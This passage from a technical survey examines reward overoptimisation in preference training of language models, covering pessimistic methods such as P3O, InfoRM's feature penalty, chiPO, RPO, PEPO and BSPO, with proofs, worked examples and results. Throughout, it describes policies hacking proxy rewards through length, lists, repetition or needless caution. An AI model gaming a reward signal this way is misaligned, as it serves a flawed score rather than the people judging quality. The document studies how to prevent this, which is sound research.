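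On summarisation, both pessimistic methods reached higher win rates than the baselines. Their win rates did not decline with further training, while DPO's declined substantially. REINFORCE scored higher than the pessimistic methods on the preference model used in training, which is the usual pattern of overoptimisation. However, the judge's instructions described a rater who prefers "very short and high quality summaries". The baselines wrote longer summaries, so that instruction may explain part of the difference in win rates.

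The dialogue results are more informative because the judge's instructions there did not mention length. P3O and PRPO beat DPO and REINFORCE in direct comparisons. Nash-EMA performed about as well as P3O and PRPO, but its responses were 40 to 50% longer and more than half contained lists. REINFORCE wrote nearly every response as a list. P3O and PRPO used lists about as often as the data did, and they beat Nash-EMA easily when the judge's instructions also favoured concise answers.

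Choosing the reward model adversarially is the best available answer to shared errors, because lists and length are among the hacks that ensembles left in place. An adversary can search for a model that fits the recorded choices without rewarding lists, whereas an ensemble contains such a model only if a random seed happens to produce one. The search cannot help if the annotators preferred lists regardless of content, because every model that fits their choices would then reward lists too. Gupta and colleagues did not run ensembles as a baseline, so the comparison between the two methods is indirect.

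The language-model experiments also did not test the main theoretical idea, because the setting that pulls the opponent towards the data was zero in the reported runs. Gupta and colleagues argue that this setting makes no difference when the reference model resembles the source of the data, as it did here. Only a small experiment with three possible outputs tested the restriction on the opponent directly. The restriction gave the safest results when the rarely sampled output was truly bad, but ordinary training without pessimism could do better when that output was good.

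P3O needs memory for two more networks than REINFORCE: the averaged opponent and a frozen copy of the preference model. It also has to train the preference model at every step, and in the summarisation test that model was about four times the size of the policy.

### A penalty in the reward model's own features

The information-bottleneck penalty of Miao and colleagues uses the idea of the linear lower bound, but with features that training has compressed. Their reward model, InfoRM, turns each response into 128 or 256 numbers with random noise added, and predicts the reward from these numbers alone. A penalty during training removes information that does not help predict preferences. This is meant to remove features, such as length, that happen to accompany good answers.

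When policies trained on such rewards began to hack them, the hacked responses showed up as outliers in this compressed space. GPT-4 had identified these responses as repetitive, needlessly cautious or off the point. The pattern held for four language models on 15 datasets, but not in the internal features of an ordinary reward model, where outliers were often harmless. Miao and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward,

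w · √( (s − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − μ) ),

where s is the compressed version of the response, μ and C are the mean and covariance of s over responses from the SFT model, and w is a weight, for which 0.1 worked best. The distance is large when a response is unusual in a direction in which SFT responses hardly vary.

One experiment compared the new penalty directly with the usual KL penalty, using the same InfoRM reward for both. The table gives the new penalty's percentages of wins, ties and losses, again judged by GPT-4.

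| Language model | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 62.4 / 20.8 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 42.0 / 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.7 / 33.4 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 39.5 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 / 31.8 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 40.9 / 27.5 |

The gain is large for helpfulness and small for harmlessness. Miao and colleagues tried eight KL weights from 0.0001 to 1, so a badly chosen baseline probably doesn't explain the gain. They suggest that the KL penalty restricts the choice of every token, while their penalty lets the policy write differently as long as the reward model's features stay in a familiar range.

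On harmlessness prompts, the better reward model, InfoRM, used without any penalty, lost more often than it won against an ordinary reward with a KL penalty. It lost 27.3% of comparisons and won 25.1% on Llama3-8B, and lost 37.8% and won 29.7% on Qwen2.5-7B. With the new penalty added, InfoRM won more often than it lost on both models. This is further reason to doubt that improving the reward always makes a constraint unnecessary.

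Miao and colleagues prove under two assumptions that their penalty is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, using the same kind of confidence set as Zhu and colleagues. The first assumption is that the reward is linear in the compressed features, although InfoRM computes it from them with a small neural network. The second is that the responses in the preference data come from the SFT model, but in the experiments the SFT models were trained on ShareGPT conversations and the preference pairs came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. The penalty therefore shares a weakness with the KL penalty, because it measures distance from the SFT model rather than from the reward model's data.

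One step of the proof also claims an equality that doesn't hold in general. It replaces the worst case for the policy as a whole with the worst case for each response, which is at least as pessimistic and often much more so. Suppose the unknown weight of a feature is either +1 or −1, and a policy produces equal numbers of responses with feature values of +1 and −1. Its average reward is 0 with either weight, but the worst-case reward for each response is −1. The penalty is better described as a behaviour constraint that measures distance in the reward model's features instead of in token probabilities.

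This penalty takes little compute because it uses features that the reward model has already computed, whereas a KL penalty requires running a frozen copy of the language model on every response. Miao and colleagues instead compare k² operations for k features with one operation per vocabulary entry for KL, but at 256 features k² is about 65,000, which is no smaller than many vocabularies.

The same distance can also be used to decide when to stop training. Miao and colleagues measure the share of responses that fall beyond the distance expected to contain 99% of SFT responses, and stop when that share jumps. On Llama2-7B with an ordinary reward model, stopping this way gave better results than training with a KL penalty.

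## How can preference training on fixed data be made pessimistic?

Methods such as PET and P3O lower the scores given by a separate reward or preference model. DPO has no such model, and its reward is implicit in the policy's probabilities. Making DPO pessimistic therefore means changing its loss so that a response gains less probability when the data contain little evidence for it.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether such a change could help at all. Overoptimisation might occur because preference pairs contain too little information for any algorithm to avoid it, or because existing algorithms use the information badly. Huang and colleagues mostly blame the algorithms, and their argument depends on how well the data cover different policies.

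### Covering one good policy or every policy

Suppose that the reference model wrote the responses in the preference data. The *coverage coefficient* of a policy π is then

C(π) = E_π[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

The coverage coefficient averages, over the policy's own responses, how many times more likely each one is under the policy than under the reference model. A high coefficient means poor coverage, despite the name. The coefficient equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the reference model, so it is 1 for the reference model. A policy that always gives the same response has a coefficient of 2 if the reference model gives that response half the time, and 20 if it does so 5% of the time.

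The coefficient C limits how much accuracy a reward estimate can lose when the policy changes. If the estimate has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference model's responses, its average error on the policy's responses is at most ε · √C. An error of 0.1 can grow to 0.2 at C = 4 and to 2 at C = 400.

Theorists use the coefficient to state two kinds of guarantee. With a *single-policy* guarantee, the number of pairs needed to do nearly as well as some good policy depends on the coefficient of that policy alone, even if the data cover every other policy badly. With an *all-policy* guarantee, the number depends on the largest coefficient of any policy that training could produce. The all-policy guarantee is useless for text, because at least one of the roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token responses has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less under the reference model, and a policy that always wrote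 that response would have a coefficient of at least 10⁴⁷⁰.

DPO has only the all-policy guarantee, as Zhu and colleagues showed for linear rewards. It optimises its fitted reward without allowing for errors in it, so a proof has to account for the reward's error on any policy DPO might produce. The KL penalty does little to narrow that set of policies, because if rewards span a range of R, the optimal policy under the penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β).

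Single-policy guarantees are also limited, because they are informative mainly about policies much less than 9 nats from the reference model. The coefficient is at least the exponential of the KL divergence, so at 9 nats, an ordinary distance in RLHF, it is at least 8,100.

### Why DPO makes preferred responses less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred response loses probability. If the preferred response drops from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%, the difference rises from 0 to 1.6 and the loss falls, but 14 percentage points of probability have moved to responses outside the pair.

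Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, describe an extreme case with three responses. The reference model gives *a* and *b* probabilities of 45% each and *c* the remaining 10%, and the data consist of one comparison, in which *a* is preferred to *b*. Any policy that sometimes produces *a* and never produces *b* minimises DPO's loss. This includes a policy that produces *a* half the time and *c* the other half, even if *c* is worthless. In their training runs with models of about 7 billion parameters, the log-probability of preferred responses fell steadily under DPO.

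Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace the fall to DPO's implicit penalty. When the policy is close to the reference model, the loss contains a squared log-ratio term. If the pairs were fresh samples from the current policy, the gradient of this term would match that of the KL penalty. On fixed pairs from the reference model, the gradient has an additional part that lowers the probability of both recorded responses. This part grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, so the penalty restrains the policy least when it has moved furthest.

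A fall in these probabilities is not always harmful. If weak models wrote the data, a better policy should give their responses less probability. The danger is that the lost probability moves to responses about which DPO has no information.

### χPO: one extra term in the loss

Huang and colleagues propose χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), which changes one line of DPO. Let z be the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Where DPO uses log z, χPO uses

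φ(z) = z + log z.

For a preferred response with ratio z₁ and a rejected one with ratio z₂, the loss is

−log σ( clip[ β · φ(z₁) − β · φ(z₂) ] ),

where the clipping keeps the difference between −2R and 2R.

The new term comes from a different penalty in the RLHF objective. Instead of β times the KL divergence, the policy pays β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. This sum is the average, over the reference model's responses, of ½(z − 1)² + z · log z, and the derivative of that expression is z + log z. At the optimum, the derivative of the penalty balances the reward, so

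r(x, y) = β · (z + log z) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels, as it does in the derivation of DPO.

The chi-squared part of the penalty makes the method pessimistic. Without the KL part, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula fails for those responses. Adding the KL part prevents this, however small its weight, and leaves the guarantee unchanged.

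If β = 0.1 and a response's reward is 1 above the constant, DPO's formula raises its probability by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. χPO's formula raises it by a factor of only 7.9, because 7.9 + log 7.9 is about 10. In general, the largest possible factor is about 1 + R/β for χPO and exp(R/β) for DPO. When the factor z is far below 1, the logarithm dominates φ, so χPO treats responses that are losing probability much as DPO does.

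One can also keep a separate reward model and train the policy using PPO with a chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for this version, provided the penalty is smoothed so that very large ratios don't dominate it.

### The proof: bias and overoptimisation

The proof compares the trained policy π̂ with any good policy π*, using π̂'s implicit reward r̂ = β · φ(z). Fitting the preferences makes r̂ accurate on the reference model's responses, with a mean squared error ε² that shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n pairs. Because r̂ is defined from π̂, π̂ is the policy that maximises r̂ minus the penalty. So π̂ scores at least as high as π* on this penalised reward, and its true reward can be lower than that of π* only if the penalised reward is inaccurate for at least one of them.

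The *bias* is the amount by which the penalised reward underrates π*. Up to constant factors, it is at most

ε · √C(π*) + β · C(π*),

which is the reward error on π* plus the penalty that π* would pay. The *overoptimisation error* is the amount by which the penalised reward overrates π̂, and is at most

ε · √C(π̂) − ½β · C(π̂), up to a constant.

C(π̂) is unknown in advance and could be very large, but as it increases, the subtracted penalty grows faster than the error, so the error minus the penalty never exceeds ε²/(2β). With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, that limit is 0.05. A KL penalty gives no such limit, because it is at most β · log C, which grows more slowly than the error. With the same ε and β and C = 1,000,000, the possible error is 100, while the KL penalty is at most 1.4.

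A large β increases the bias, and a small β increases the overoptimisation error. The best compromise sets β in proportion to ε/√C(π*), and the shortfall is then at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √( C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

Here V limits the range of the implicit rewards, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The bound includes only the coverage of π*, so this is a single-policy guarantee.

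KL penalties may work better than this comparison suggests. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that a KL penalty combined with a pessimistic reward estimate also needs only single-policy coverage. The number of samples needed for an error of e grows as 1/e, not 1/e². Penalties based on strongly convex functions, a class that excludes KL, achieve the same rate without pessimism or single-policy coverage. However, the error in these results is measured on reward minus the penalty, so they do not directly show how much true reward a policy earns.

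### A worked example with four responses

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four possible responses, including a good one and a bad one that each have a probability of 5% under the reference model. The dataset has ten pairs, and the learner considers only two reward functions, the true one and a mistaken one that swaps the rewards of the good and bad responses. There is a 12% chance that neither the good nor the bad response appears in the data, and then both reward functions fit equally well. If the learner picks the mistaken one, the two formulas give the following policies with β = 0.1.

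| Response | True reward | Mistaken reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| Good | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad | 0 | 1 | 5% | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 40% | under 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

No method could identify the good response from these data. The data cover the safe response well, with a coverage coefficient of 2, and χPO moves towards it despite the mistaken reward. DPO lowers the probability of every response in the data, even the safe one, which tends to win its comparisons.

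DPO can do better than the table shows. At β = 0.56, it would reach an average true reward of 0.34, compared with 0.37 for χPO at its best β. With 1,000 pairs and the two rare responses correspondingly rarer, the best settings give 0.47 for DPO and 0.497 for χPO, while the safe response earns 0.5. So when there is only one prompt, choosing β well is enough to fix DPO's poor performance.

Huang and colleagues rule out this escape by adding a second prompt whose safe response is only slightly better than the others. DPO needs a small β to prefer that safe response and a large β to avoid the bad response to the original prompt, so no single value does both. With probability of at least 6%, DPO's shortfall is either at least 1/16 or at least proportional to 1/log n, depending on β, while χPO's shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Real training sets contain thousands of prompts with different reward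 gaps, so this conflict is probably common, though the theorem shows only that it can happen.

### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and about 93,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with those in the supervised dataset on 512 prompts. The table gives the average win rate over three seeds, with standard errors.

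| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

At DPO's usual setting (β = 0.05 and one pass), the two methods perform equally well. Long training and a weak penalty ruin DPO's performance but harm χPO much less, although χPO still lost 8 points between the second and fourth pass at β = 0.05. Comparing the methods at the same β favours χPO, because the same β gives it a stronger penalty, as shown by its policies staying much closer to the reference model. It is fairer to compare each method's best result, and these differ by 0.7 points.

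The loss used in training also differed from the one in the theorem. Raw probability ratios made training unstable, so the researchers tried replacing the ratio z with its fourth root and giving the logarithm a smaller weight, and tuned both choices. Judging by their list of settings, only the run with two passes at β = 0.05 seems to have used the full chi-squared term. The fourth root allows ratios up to roughly (1 + R/β)⁴, a much weaker limit, and Huang and colleagues say that its guarantee improves more slowly with data. The experiment is therefore better evidence for penalties stronger than KL in general than for the chi-squared penalty in particular.

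### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee assumes that the model can represent the best policy under the true reward and the combined penalty, an assumption called *realisability*. It also assumes that the implicit rewards stay within the range V for every policy the model can represent. Clipping enforces a similar limit during training. Excluding the policies that exceed the range would be cleaner in theory but hard in practice.

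The factor e^(2R) is a bigger obstacle to using the bound as a guide. The number of pairs required includes a factor of e^(4R), which is about 55 for a reward range of 1 and nearly 500 million for a range of 5. A range of 5 is not unusual, since it means the best response beats the worst 99.3% of the time. Huang and colleagues attribute the factor to the Bradley-Terry model and note that earlier guarantees have it too. When one response almost always wins, a recorded win gives little information about how much higher its reward is.

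β is also hard to choose, because the best value depends on the unknown coverage of the policy one hopes to match. A default that ignores coverage replaces C with C² in the bound, so matching a policy with C = 100 would take 100 times as many pairs. Huang and colleagues prove that, in a slightly narrower setting, one β gives the better rate against all policies at once, but they know of no way to find it from the data. In practice one would tune β by having people or another model judge new responses, but purely offline training lacks those judgments.

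The result also relies on Bradley-Terry preferences. If preferences can form cycles, as P3O allows, Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough. They construct two cases in which the data cover an unbeatable policy well, yet every algorithm has an expected error of at least 1/8 in one of them, however much data it gets. An iterative version of χPO, which repeatedly trains against its own previous policy, needs the stronger condition that the data cover a nearly best reply to every policy. Another extension, *SquareχPO* (2025), handles preference labels that are corrupted or have noise added for privacy.

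### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

The main rival to χPO keeps DPO's loss and adds ordinary imitation of good responses. Liu and colleagues call it regularised preference optimisation (RPO) and minimise

DPO loss − w · β · E[ log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from a baseline distribution.

The baseline is the preferred responses in the dataset. In the three-response example, the extra term forces the probability of response a to 100%, which leaves none for c.

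The imitation term follows from a pessimistic objective. An adversary chooses the reward function that makes the policy look worst relative to the baseline, but is penalised for fitting the preferences badly. The policy maximises its reward under that choice, minus the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues reverse the order, so that the adversary chooses first and the policy is optimised for that choice. The optimal policy for any reward function is given by the exponential formula that DPO also uses. Substituting this formula into the objective leaves the DPO loss plus the imitation term. The adversary is much like PET's, but the resulting loss has no separate reward model.

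Liu and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for the original order, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The guarantee's measure of coverage depends on the reward functions under consideration and can be more favourable than C, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Reversing the order is valid if the set of possible reward functions is *convex*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Linear rewards satisfy this, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, because averaging the outputs of two networks can give a function that no network of that size can produce.

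Huang and colleagues show that the condition matters, using the same two-prompt construction as for DPO. The two reward functions are mirror images, so the imitation term has the same value for both, and the learner may again choose the mistaken one. Adding averages of the two functions as candidates would prevent this. With one prompt, ten pairs and β = 0.1, the imitation term would favour the even average, which gives the good and bad responses rewards of 0.5 each. The resulting policy chooses the safe response 83% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.498, compared with 0.03 under the mistaken function.

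The counterexample has only two reward functions, while a large network can represent many, perhaps including one close to the average. The counterexample refutes the general guarantee for RPO, but gives little reason to expect RPO to fail in practice.

Huang and colleagues make the same objection to related methods by Fisch and colleagues and by Cen and colleagues. Cen and colleagues prove their guarantee for linear policies. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) add that this guarantee's bound still contains a term that depends on coverage of all policies, in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*.

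RPO kept the preferred responses more likely during training than DPO did, as intended, but its gains in answer quality were small. Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, based on Mistral and Gemma, and GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO in 56% and 54% of comparisons, respectively. With 150 comparisons per model, the standard error is about 4 points. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of answers to general instructions, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 21.2% with DPO to 23.3% with RPO for the Mistral model, and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the Gemma model.

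### Independent comparisons

Nguyen and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-3.2-3B. For summarisation, they used a gold reward model to label the pairs and judge the results. With a weak penalty (β = 0.01), χPO was the only earlier method that avoided overoptimisation. DPO, RPO and length-penalised DPO all peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. This is good independent support for χPO's robustness.

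The results were mixed with β = 0.05 and one pass through the data. The first results column below shows the win rate, judged by GPT-4, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10.

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| RPO | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
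| Importance-weighted DPO | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

At this setting, the two pessimistic methods did worse than plain DPO on two of the three tests. The differences on AlpacaEval 2 are about the size of its sampling error. Pessimism seems to help when training would otherwise go too far, and can worsen results when it would not.

The last method, Nguyen and colleagues' own, multiplies each pair's loss by the probability ratios of both responses, up to a cap. If both responses have become half as likely as under the reference model, the pair gets a quarter of its original weight. The policy therefore stops learning from responses it would no longer write, which prevents DPO from lowering their probabilities indefinitely. On summarisation with a weak penalty, training settled at a KL divergence of about 30 nats without anyone having to choose a stopping point.

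### When other models wrote the data

χPO measures coverage by the reference model's probabilities, so its guarantee fails if the reference model did not produce the data. Barla and colleagues point out that this is common. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose token probabilities are not available to people training smaller models.

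They show the problem in a test with three actions. The data contain the best action 93% of the time, but the reference model gives it a probability of only 1 in 4,000, so χPO treats it as poorly supported and mostly chooses a worse action. Even with exactly correct average rewards, χPO's formula gives the best action a probability of only about 12% at the test's β of 0.001. The mismatch is extreme, but the test shows that a stronger penalty for leaving the reference model can do more harm than a weak one when that model matches the data poorly.

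Barla and colleagues make a similar criticism of RPO. It seems less serious for RPO because the imitation term needs only samples from the baseline, which the dataset already contains when the preferred responses serve as the baseline. However, RPO's bound still includes the KL divergence between the good policy and the reference model.

As an alternative, *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) estimates how uncertain each preference is and adds penalties to DPO based on those estimates. The Energy Factor scheme performed best in experiments that the paper describes as illustrative, and the paper recommends tests on stronger models. Penalising doubtful pairs should limit the damage from unreliable labels, but it offers less protection against responses that appear in no pair, which gain probability when DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair.

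Barla and colleagues' own method, PEPO, uses disagreement between policies. It splits the preference pairs into separate parts and trains a small add-on to the same base model on each part, with a slightly modified DPO loss. At generation time, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any of these policies gives each token, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If one policy gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, and another gives them 50%, 5% and 45%, the minimums are 50%, 5% and 5%. After rescaling, the token on which both policies agree has a probability of about 83%.

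Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO's best win rate against the starting model was 76.1%, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with a supervised loss. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Each result comes from one training seed and the method's best epoch, so the comparison reflects peak quality more than how well each method withstands long training. In a separate comparison across epochs, DPO's win rate rose and then fell, while PEPO's levelled off if its ensemble had enough members. Too many members also hurt performance, because each was trained on less data.

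PEPO's single-policy guarantee does not require knowing who wrote the data, but it covers only the *tabular* case, in which the learner estimates a separate value for every prompt and response. The number of pairs it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so the bound is not useful for text. Barla and colleagues list a guarantee that covers both unknown data sources and general models as an open problem.

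The token-by-token rule is also an approximation. The exact method compares the probabilities of whole responses and rejects most samples when ensemble members disagree. It took about 80 hours to run AlpacaEval 2 on an A100 GPU, compared with 1.25 hours for the token-level version. Both versions produce an ensemble rather than a single model, so all members are needed to generate text. Barla and colleagues consider the ensemble unsuitable as a starting point for further training.

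## Can training be limited to responses the reward model can judge?

The KL penalty and χPO both measure how far a policy has moved from the reference model, even when other models wrote the reward model's training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), which bases its constraint on those training data instead. BSPO estimates which tokens could plausibly come next in the data and gives every other token the lowest possible value. The policy still trains online with PPO, but these low values discourage it from writing responses that the reward model has no basis for scoring.

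### Distance and support

A support constraint forbids actions that the behaviour policy almost never takes. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, the paper that introduced BEAR, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) formalised this by requiring π(a|s) to be 0 wherever π_b(a|s) is below a threshold ε. A low ε lets the policy take actions whose value estimates are unreliable, while a high ε excludes good actions. According to *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy should ideally be free to choose among the remaining actions without further restriction.

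A policy can fail a limit on distance from the behaviour policy but pass a limit on support, or the reverse. Suppose the behaviour policy writes 50-token replies and, at each position, gives a plainer synonym a probability of 20%. A policy that always picks the plainer word has a KL divergence of 50 × ln 5, about 80 nats, although every word it uses is common in the data. Another policy copies the behaviour policy except at one position, where it picks a one-in-a-million token 1% of the time. Its KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but the reward model has probably never seen that token in that position.

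A single penalty weight also suits some positions better than others. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) finds that distance constraints can fail when the recorded behaviour varies widely in some states and hardly at all in others. In text, a dozen adjectives may fit one position, while the next digit of a sum has only one correct value. A penalty weak enough to allow any of those adjectives may be too weak to prevent a wrong digit. Recent work on offline reinforcement learning still criticises distance penalties. *LASER* (2026), for example, notes that they may let unfamiliar actions through or hold back improvement, depending on the distance.

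π_b was unknown in BEAR, so the method compared samples from the two policies and enforced the support constraint only approximately. Token probabilities make this constraint much easier to apply to text.

### ScoreLM and the diagnostic

A reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score. Dai and colleagues' version, ScoreLM, keeps the original output layer and adds a scoring layer alongside it. Training minimises the usual preference loss plus 0.01 times the next-token loss on the preference data. The next-token loss trains the original output layer to estimate π_b for that data. This takes little extra compute, because RLHF already runs the reward model on every response. ScoreLM predicted held-out preferences about as well as ordinary reward models of the same three sizes.

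To test whether the reward is more reliable on supported responses, the researchers collected the responses that ordinary PPO generated during training. They counted a response as unsupported if it contained any unsupported token. They paired each response with one the initial model wrote for the same prompt, and checked whether the proxy reward model and a stronger "gold" reward model gave the higher score to the same response. The table shows the rate of agreement in three runs with different random seeds.

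| Run | Supported responses | Unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the proxy was much less informative about unsupported responses. Dai and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation, but part of the gap may have other causes. Unsupported responses became more common later in training, when PPO had also pushed responses further towards the proxy's errors. Longer responses have more chances to contain an unsupported token, and PPO's responses grew almost to the length limit. Comparing supported and unsupported responses of equal length from the same stage of training would separate these effects.

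### The operator and its guarantees

BSPO replaces the ordinary backup with

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · average of Q(s′, a′) over the policy's next tokens a′, if π_b(a|s) > 0,

Q(s, a) ← Q_min, otherwise,

where Q_min is the lowest total reward that any text could earn.

Suppose a text has two possible next tokens. The supported one has a value of 2, the unsupported one has a mistaken value of 9, and the policy picks the unsupported one 10% of the time. Ignoring discounting, the ordinary backup gives the text a value of 2.7. BSPO replaces the 9 with Q_min, here −15, which lowers the text's value to 0.3, so the policy also becomes less likely to write the text that leads to this choice. Once the policy stops picking the unsupported token, both methods give the text a value of 2.

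Mao, Zhang and colleagues had proposed the same operator for robotics in *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), to address a problem with CQL. CQL lowers an action's value by α(π/π_b − 1). If the policy has raised a good action from 5% in the data to 50%, CQL lowers its value by 9α, and if the policy has cut a bad action from 50% to 5%, CQL raises its value by 0.9α. On data full of bad actions, this pulls the policy back towards them. The support-based operator changes neither value, because both actions appear in the data.

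Dai and colleagues prove that their operator is a *contraction*, meaning that one application shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of value estimates to at most γ times its size. This holds because unsupported tokens have the same constant value in both sets and supported tokens follow the ordinary backup. Repeated backups therefore converge to a single set of values from any starting point. In that set, no supported token's value exceeds its ordinary value, and the two are equal if the policy uses only supported tokens. They also prove that choosing the highest-valued token in every state, then recomputing the values, keeps improving the policy until it is the best supported one.

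These results assume exact values for every possible prefix and exact knowledge of which tokens have zero probability, whereas PPO makes small updates to a network from sampled responses. *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao et al., 2023) allows for approximation and sampling errors, but it proves only safe improvement at each step, and for a different algorithm. More importantly, "best" here means best according to the proxy reward. If the reward model overrates a response made entirely of supported tokens, the theorem implies that BSPO will move towards that response.

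In practice, the critic learns V-values, which is equivalent to learning Q-values because appending a token is deterministic. When the last token of a text is unsupported, the critic's target is fixed at −15. Constants from −10 to −25 gave similar results.

The share of this penalty that reaches the policy depends on λ, a PPO setting that controls how much a token's credit relies on the critic rather than on the rewards that followed. At λ = 1, the critic's estimate for the text after a token cancels out of that token's credit, so BSPO's penalty on the token disappears too. At λ = 0.95, a common choice, 5% of the penalty remains, so a drop from an ordinary value of 2 to −15 would lower the token's credit by 0.85. Dai and colleagues do not list their λ, which anyone repeating the work would need. Their pseudocode also keeps a KL penalty as a compatible extra but does not give its weight.

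### What the experiments found

The main experiments trained Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model, against proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The gold model, built on Llama3-8B, was trained on 57,000 UltraFeedback pairs and then used to relabel 30,000 examples for training the proxies. The baselines were PPO with and without a KL penalty, ensembles of four reward models combined by the lowest-score and variance-penalised rules, and constrained PPO, which is designed to hold the proxy reward at a preset level.

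With all three proxies, BSPO's proxy and gold rewards kept rising, and it finished with the highest gold reward. For most baselines, the proxy reward rose while the gold reward fell. Constrained PPO held the proxy reward near its target, but the gold reward kept changing, so a stable proxy score did not guarantee stable quality. The number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply when ordinary methods overoptimised and stayed low under BSPO. This confirms that the penalty worked as designed, but it does not establish that unsupported tokens caused the other methods' decline in gold reward.

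The comparison with KL penalties of different strengths supports the main argument more directly. BSPO's gold reward was still rising at KL divergences past the point where the KL-penalised policies' gold reward had begun to fall. Distance from the initial model was therefore a poor predictor of when the proxy reward would stop tracking the gold reward.

BSPO also kept improving when the researchers corrupted 15% of the proxy's training labels and when they switched to the smaller AlpacaFarm dataset. DPO won 26.3% of its direct comparisons with BSPO, and RPO won 29.7%. Dai and colleagues attribute these results to BSPO's ability to explore new responses. But exploration alone cannot explain them, because ordinary PPO also explores and lost to both DPO and RPO.

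The gold model was trained on the same dataset that supplied the proxies' examples, so a response unlike the proxies' data is probably unlike the gold model's data too. Some of the disagreement over unsupported responses may therefore be the gold model's error. A further test used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the original UltraFeedback preferences, with GPT-4o as judge. The table gives the models' Elo ratings, which summarise their win rates against each other. The untrained model's rating was 1178.

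| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1182 | 1164 |
| Lowest-score ensemble | 1202 | 1195 |
| BSPO | 1225 | 1254 |

The final BSPO model won 61.5% of comparisons with the initial model and 56.8% with the final ensemble-trained model. These results are useful support because the judge was outside the training set-up, but the margin over the ensemble-trained model is moderate, and no human raters took part.

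The experiments don't test whether the value penalty is the best way to enforce support. A simpler method would ban tokens below the threshold during generation, much as BCQ filters its actions, and train with ordinary PPO. Generation would be slower because it would need the reward model's token probabilities, but comparing the two methods would show how much the special backup contributes.

### How rare is unsupported?

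A language model's softmax output layer gives every token a nonzero probability, so every token would count as supported under a literal reading of the definition. BSPO therefore treats a token as unsupported if its estimated probability is 10⁻⁴ or less. Thresholds of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ all prevented overoptimisation and reached good policies, while policies improved more slowly with 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷. Dai and colleagues suggest that the highest threshold excluded usable tokens and the lowest allowed unfamiliar ones.

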